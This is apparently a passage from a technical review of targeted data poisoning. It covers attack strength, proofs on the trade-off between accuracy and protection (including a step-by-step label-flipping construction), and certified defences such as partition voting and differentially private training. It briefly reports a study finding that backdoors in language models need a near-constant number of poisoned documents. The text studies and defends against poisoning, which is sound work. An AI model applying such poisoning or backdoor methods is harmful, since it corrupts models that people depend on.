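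A second version of the attack, which matches the lengths of the gradients as well as their directions, was stronger than the standard version at widths below 16. It did not improve as the networks got wider, and at the usual width it succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 91% for the standard version. A researcher who used only the standard attack would therefore overestimate the safety of narrow networks. Geiping and colleagues report no clean accuracy for the different widths, so the test links vulnerability to capacity but does not show how it relates to accuracy.

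Evidence on much larger models comes mainly from other kinds of poisoning. The earlier finding that larger models suffered more damage involved groups of inputs and wrong labels. For language models, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) reports that planting a backdoor took nearly the same number of poisoned documents across model sizes. Because the attack was a backdoor, this result does not show whether a larger model is easier to poison on a single unaltered target.

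## Does protection against targeted poisoning cost accuracy?

A vote among models trained on small samples protects a prediction, but each model learns from less data, so a developer may have to give up some accuracy. The idea of a trade-off between accuracy and protection combines three claims that need separate evidence: that an attacker can defeat any sufficiently accurate learner on some data, that today's defences reduce accuracy, and that accuracy itself makes a model easier to poison. Proofs support a version of the first claim, which concerns the worst case, and experiments support the second, but neither shows that the third is true.

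### When the budget grows more slowly than the data

A family of classifiers is learnable if, given enough examples, some learner can reach any desired accuracy on all data that a member of the family fits perfectly. Classifiers with flat boundaries in a fixed number of dimensions are one example. Gao and colleagues prove that every learnable family stays learnable under targeted poisoning if the budget b grows more slowly than the number N of training examples.

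The simplest learner trains only on √(N/b) randomly drawn examples, where N is the number of training examples and b is the attacker's poisoning budget. With N = 60,000 and b = 100, it trains on about 24 examples, and the chance that any of them is poisoned is at most √(b/N), or about 4%. This learner works only if the attacker has to choose the poison before the draw.

If the attacker knows the random choices, the learner instead splits the data into about √(bN) groups, trains a model on each and takes a vote. With the same numbers, there are about 2,450 groups of 24 examples, and the attacker can affect at most 100 of them, again about 4%. The vote margin also gives a certificate for each prediction.

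The groups grow slowly as the dataset grows. If the poisoning budget is √N, a dataset of a million examples can include 1,000 poisoned ones, and each group has about 32 examples. With a trillion examples and a million poisoned ones, each group has 1,000. Protection therefore does not reduce accuracy in the limit, but at any realistic dataset size each model trains on a tiny part of the data.

### The two-circle construction

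The result changes when the attacker controls a fixed fraction β of the training set, however small. Gao and colleagues prove this with data on two circles, one directly above the other:

1. Place one circle of radius 1 at height +1 and another at height −1, both centred on the vertical axis. Inputs fall evenly on the two circles. Those on the upper circle have the label +1 and those on the lower circle −1.
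2. Let the learner choose among all planes through the origin, the point midway between the circles' centres. The horizontal plane separates the classes perfectly.
3. Pick a target, say on the upper circle, and mark an arc around it that contains a share β/3 of all inputs.
4. Mark the arc on the lower circle that lies exactly opposite, through the origin.
5. Flip the label of every training example in either arc.

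With 60,000 examples and β = 1%, the attacker may change 600 labels. Each arc spans 2.4 degrees and contains about 200 examples, so the attack takes about 400 flips.

The flipped labels look like clean data labeled by a different plane. A plane through the origin that passes through both ends of the upper arc also passes through both ends of the lower one. This plane separates each arc from the rest of its circle and fits every altered label, including the label −1 around the target. The learner cannot tell whether an attacker flipped the labels or the true boundary is tilted. A learner that is accurate for every possible plane must therefore learn the tilted one and misclassify the target.

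Suppose the learner returns a plane that still gives the target its true label. A plane crosses each circle at most twice, so it can't differ from the tilted boundary at the target alone. Measured against the tilted boundary's labels, it mislabels at least half of both arcs or an even larger part of the circles elsewhere. Its error is then at least β/3, or 0.33% in the example. A learner that reliably gets below that error on clean data labeled by any plane therefore can't protect the target.

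A learner that may return other shapes could leave a small exception in the middle of the arc. To prevent this, the attacker shifts both arcs by a random amount, so the target can lie anywhere in its arc. The learner then has to keep the old label on much of the arc to have a good chance of classifying the target correctly, which again makes it inaccurate on clean data from the tilted plane.

As the learner's clean error approaches zero, its error under attack approaches 100%. If the poisoning budget is 1% and the learner reliably gets its clean error down to about 0.007%, the proof guarantees that its error under attack is at least 80%, with probability at least 80% over the training data.

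A classifier trained on any one of the poisoned training sets still classifies more than 99% of inputs correctly, because the two arcs contain only 0.67% of them. The attacker can defeat almost every target, but only by using different arcs for each one. Earlier work showed that a learner can keep its error on the order of b/N against an indiscriminate attacker, who has to cause all its errors with one training set.

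Gao and colleagues also conclude from the same proof that a learner able to withstand targeted poisoning must have an error at least on the order of b/N. At a budget of 1%, this may be only a fraction of a percentage point. The bound applies only to a learner that has to work for every plane. A learner that knew in advance that the boundary was horizontal would need no training data and would lose no accuracy.

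### How large the unavoidable error is

Accepting some error can also be enough for protection. When some classifier in the family is perfect, the best achievable error under attack is on the order of dη, where d is the VC dimension and η the fraction of the training set that the attacker may replace. The proof by Hanneke and colleagues gives an explicit upper bound of 42dη:

- The learner splits the data into groups of about 1/(7η) examples and trains on each. With the best known method, the expected error of each model is at most about 7dη.
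- The chance that a sixth or more of the models misclassify a given target is then at most six times as large, which is 42dη.
- The attacker can reach at most another sixth of the groups. In all other cases, fewer than a third of the models are wrong, and the vote gives the right answer.

For planes through the origin in three dimensions, d is 3. If the attacker can replace six of the 60,000 training examples, the learner uses 42 groups of about 1,430 examples, and its error under attack is at most 1.3%.

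This doesn't contradict the two-circle result, because the learner keeps its groups the same size as the data grow. More data adds voters without making each one more accurate, so the learner's clean error need not approach zero. The learner gives up that last improvement in accuracy in exchange for protection against targeted poisoning.

The bound is of no use for the digit experiment. A linear classifier that separates two digits using 784 pixels and an offset has a VC dimension of 785. With 100 poisoned images in 60,000, dη is about 1.31, which is above the maximum possible error of one even before multiplying by 42. The learner would have about 700 groups of 86 images, and each group would be far too small to determine the classifier's 785 parameters. Even with a single replaced image, the bound on the error is 55%, and with two it is above 100%.

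Hanneke and colleagues also prove that, for some data, the attacker can force an error of at least dη/32 or 1%, whichever is smaller. With 100 poisoned digits, this lower bound is 1%. The theory therefore puts the unavoidable worst-case error between 1% and 100%. The proof uses inputs so rare that the attacker can often relabel every training copy of the target. This attack works on all learners, accurate or not, so protection doesn't cause the resulting error.

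Data can also be much easier to protect than in the worst case. Gao and colleagues consider inputs spread evenly over a sphere, with a plane through its centre as the true boundary. Their learner returns the plane that makes the fewest errors on the training data, so it gives up no accuracy for protection. An attacker can overturn a prediction only if some plane that misclassifies the target fits the poisoned data at least as well as the true plane does. Each replacement adds at most one error to the true plane and removes at most one from the other plane. With b replacements among N training points, the two planes can therefore disagree on at most a fraction 2b/N of the original data.

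A plane that misclassifies a target at an angle θ from the boundary must tilt by at least θ, so it disagrees with the true plane on at least a share θ/π of the inputs. For 100 changes in 60,000, only targets within 0.6 degrees of the boundary are at risk. About 1% of the sphere lies that close to the boundary in three dimensions, but the share rises to about 23% in 784 dimensions, because most of a high-dimensional sphere lies near any plane through its centre. Given plentiful data, at least 77% of predictions would then be safe, even though the worst-case rate gives no guarantee at this poisoned share.

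In three dimensions, the same family of classifiers is used for data on the sphere and data on the two circles. When 0.17% of the training data is poisoned, a very accurate learner can be made to misclassify almost every target on the circles but almost none on the sphere. Handwritten digits aren't distributed in either of these ways, so the theorems don't establish how much accuracy a classifier must give up for protection on MNIST.

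### Abstaining instead of making mistakes

A defence can also decline to label some inputs. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) studies learners that return a label together with a level η. The label is guaranteed to be correct if the attacker changed at most a fraction η of the training data and the true rule belongs to the learner's family of classifiers. The learner abstains when it can't give this guarantee. The guarantee is stronger than an ordinary certificate, which shows only that the attacker can't change the label, and that label may be wrong even without an attack.

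The learner considers every classifier in the family that gets at most a fraction η of the possibly poisoned training data wrong. If the attacker changed at most a fraction η of the data, the true rule is one of these classifiers, because each change adds at most one error to the true rule. In that case, if all the classifiers agree on the target's label, that label must be right. To check whether they agree, the learner can add many copies of the target with each possible label in turn and see how well the family can still fit the other examples. The heuristic attack on the MNIST networks also added copies of the target, all mislabelled, but here the developer adds copies to identify safe predictions.

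On the two circles, a learner that must guarantee its predictions at η = 1% would abstain on every input, because for every point, some plane cuts off a small arc around it and misclassifies less than 1% of the data. On the sphere, the learner would abstain only near the boundary. Balcan and colleagues prove that no learner can give this guarantee on a larger set of inputs than theirs does.

How often the learner abstains depends on the capacity of the classifier family. If the family can fit every training label and also give a new target any label, its members never all predict the same label for that target, so the learner always abstains. The method would almost never give an answer if applied directly to a large neural network. An attacker can still do harm by making the learner abstain on a chosen target.

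### When no classifier is perfect

On real data, even the best classifier in a family usually makes some errors, and this makes targeted poisoning harder to resist. In the simplest example, the training set contains 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and the learner has to predict one more, so no method can be wrong less than half the time.

A learner sees 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and predicts that the final toss will match whichever side came up more often. The attacker knows the result of the final toss and may change 100 of the training tosses. The number of heads in training is within 100 of 5,000 about 95% of the time, so the attacker can nearly always give the wrong side the majority. This raises the learner's error from 50% to about 98%. Hanneke and colleagues prove that an attacker can force any deterministic learner's error to at least twice the best possible on some data.

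A learner can do much better by drawing 100 of the 10,000 tosses at random and predicting the majority among them. On average, only one of the 100 is poisoned, and one changed toss rarely reverses the majority, so the error under attack is about 58%.

This protection reduces clean accuracy. If the coin lands heads 55% of the time, the majority of 10,000 tosses is almost always heads, so the learner's error is 45%. The majority of 100 tosses is wrong about 16% of the time, which raises the error to about 46.6%. The attacker could not have overturned the larger majority for this coin with 100 changes, but the coin's bias is not known in advance, so the learner loses accuracy anyway.

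Chornomaz and colleagues extend the idea to other families of classifiers in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*. For a finite list of M classifiers, the learner picks one at random, with a probability proportional to

e^(−tL(h)), where t = √(log M / η)

Here L(h) is the share of training examples that classifier h gets wrong. Classifiers with a lower L(h) are more likely to be chosen, but none is certain to be chosen.

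Suppose there are 1,000 classifiers and the attacker may replace 100 of 60,000 examples. Then t is about 64, and a classifier with one percentage point more training error is about half as likely to be chosen. The average training error is at most √(η log M), or 10.7 points, above that of the best classifier. In return, the attacker can shift the probability of a given label for the target by at most about 5 points, because the replacements change any L(h) by at most 1/600. Protection against a single replacement would lower training accuracy by at most 1.1 points. This limit grows with the square root of the number of replacements, so it is ten times as high for 100 times as many.

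The random choice protects the target even if the attacker sees the random numbers in advance. The learner can draw one number r between 0 and 1 and predict a label only if r is below that label's probability. An attack that shifts the probability by 5 percentage points succeeds only if r falls between the old and new probabilities.

For families measured by VC dimension, the guarantee is again too weak for the digit experiment. It requires η to be below 1/(4d), which for a linear classifier with d = 785 allows at most 19 poisoned images in 60,000. Even with one poisoned image, its constants give a bound far above 100%. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that, for every learner, there is a fixed source of data on which an attacker who controls a fixed share of the training set can force an excess error on the order of √(dη), however large the training set becomes.

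### Splitting the data into voting parts

Deep Partition Aggregation is a practical defence based on splitting and voting. Levine and Feizi assign each training image to one of k parts by a rule that depends only on that image, such as the remainder when the sum of its pixel values is divided by k. Without such a rule, inserting one image at the start of the list could move every later image into a different part. They also sort the images within each part and fix the random starting values, so that the model trained on a part can change only if that part changes.

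Suppose the target image is a 4, and 50 models vote 35 to 15 for 4 over 9. Each inserted or deleted image affects one part, so it can move at most one vote from 4 to 9. After ten such changes, the vote is at worst 25 to 25. Ties go to the smaller digit, so the prediction is still 4, and the certificate covers ten insertions or deletions. If the target were a 9 with the same lead over 4, a tie would go to 4, and the certificate would cover only nine.

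A replacement counts as two changes, so the certificate of ten covers five replacements. If the assignment rule ignores labels, as the pixel sum does, a relabelled image stays in its part and affects only one vote, so the same lead protects against ten label flips.

With 50 parts, even a unanimous vote can't certify more than 25 changes. More protection requires more parts, which leaves fewer images to train each model. The invented numbers below show what could happen to one target when the training set has 60,000 images.

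| Parts | Images per part | Votes for 4 | Votes for 9 | Insertions or deletions certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,200 | 35 | 15 | 10 |
| 500 | 120 | 300 | 200 | 50 |
| 2,500 | 24 | 1,275 | 1,225 | 25 |
| 5,000 | 12 | 2,450 | 2,550 | Prediction already wrong |

As the number of parts grows, the extra voters at first more than make up for their lower accuracy. The correct label's lead then shrinks even though the number of voters keeps growing, and eventually the vote goes to the wrong label. This happens sooner for targets that are harder to learn. Clean accuracy therefore tends to fall with more parts, while certified accuracy can rise at large poisoning budgets and fall at small ones.

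In 2020, Levine and Feizi reported how much poison their defences could provably withstand on at least half of the test images. Their second defence, for attackers who can change only labels, lets every model also learn from all the training images without their labels.

| Dataset | Insertions or deletions | Label flips (second defence) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | More than 500 | More than 600 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9 | More than 300 |
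| German traffic signs | 20 | 176 |

On MNIST, certifying 500 insertions takes a lead of at least 1,000 votes, and therefore at least 1,000 models, so each model trained on 60 images or fewer on average. For 600 label flips, each model had labels for at most about 50 images. The vote still reached a clean accuracy of more than 93%. An ordinary network in a comparison cited by Feldman reached 99.2%, so the vote's accuracy was roughly 6 percentage points lower.

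On CIFAR-10, protection is much weaker when the attacker can insert whole images. A guarantee against nine insertions or deletions covers only four replacements, while gradient matching attacks typically alter 500 images. For most images, this defence therefore can't guarantee protection against attacks of the usual size. The label-only defence does far better because it assumes the attacker can't alter the images, so its models can learn useful features from all of them.

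Later defences keep the vote but change how they divide the data. In bagging, the models' random samples can overlap, and the certificate holds with high probability rather than with certainty. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) describes Hash Bagging, which is designed to protect many predictions at once. All these voting defences can also stop backdoor attacks, provided the trigger would not fool models trained without poison.

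Finite Aggregation trains several models on each example. In its simplest version, *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* sends each part of the data to two neighbouring models. A poisoned image can then affect two votes, but there are also more models for the same amount of data per model. The attacker can no longer choose the affected models one by one. If one of the two neighbours already votes for the wrong label, changing its vote gains the attacker nothing, and two adjacent poisoned parts affect three models instead of four. The defence can therefore certify more changes without giving each model less data.

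If Wang and colleagues' conjecture is right, Deep Partition Aggregation and Finite Aggregation are already within a constant factor of the best possible defence when they use the most data-efficient learner.

### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits the influence of any one example without dividing the data. The usual method for neural networks caps the size of each example's gradient at every training step and adds random noise to the total. With privacy parameter ε, replacing one training example can multiply the probability of any training outcome by at most e^ε, so b replacements can multiply it by at most e^(bε).

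Differentially private training limits how much targeted poisoning can raise the error rate on a target. If training on clean data misclassifies the target in 1% of runs, then after an attacker replaces b training examples, the rate is at most 0.01 × e^(bε). It can reach 50% only if bε is at least about 3.9.

| Privacy parameter ε | Replacements that keep the error below 50% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
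| 0.1 | 39 |
| 0.039 | 100 |

A smaller ε requires more noise, which usually lowers clean accuracy. The guarantee also weakens quickly as the attacker changes more examples, because the factors for each changed example multiply. Many practical versions allow a small additional probability that the guarantee fails, and this probability also grows with the number of changed examples.

The random choice among 1,000 classifiers works in the same way and comes from the differential privacy literature. Chornomaz and colleagues set t for the attacker's whole budget from the start, so their guarantee is stronger than if they had trained privately for single examples and multiplied the factors.

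The private networks that Feldman cites, from 2019 or earlier, lost 10.1 percentage points of accuracy on house numbers but only 1.2 on MNIST, so the loss depends heavily on the task. Those tests used clean data, so they didn't measure how many poisoned examples the networks could withstand.

### Why the cost of a defence does not show that accuracy is dangerous

In a partition-and-vote ensemble, merging 500 parts into 50 usually makes the vote more accurate but lowers the maximum number of changes it can certify against. A more data-efficient learner can raise both accuracy and protection. In the example with 500 parts, raising the vote from 300 to 350 would increase the certificate from 50 changes to 100.

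Accuracy and protection also rose together in Levine and Feizi's results on label flips. On MNIST, an earlier defence by Rosenfeld and colleagues, which averages a linear classifier over random label flips, had a clean accuracy below 60% and could not certify most test images against 200 flips. Levine and Feizi's defence was more than 33 percentage points more accurate and certified half the images against more than three times as many flips.

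The two-circle theorem shows that a learner can't be almost perfect for every plane and also withstand a fixed share of poison on the circles. It doesn't show that a less accurate learner is safer, or that accuracy causes exposure either. If a developer made an accurate learner give a random answer 5% of the time, its clean accuracy would fall, but an attacker could still overturn the other 95% of its answers with the same poison. A learner protects a target only if its mistakes come from ignoring small groups of labels that contradict its simpler explanation of the data. Voting and private training ignore such groups by limiting the influence of each example. K-NN with a large K does the same, with a small loss of clean accuracy.
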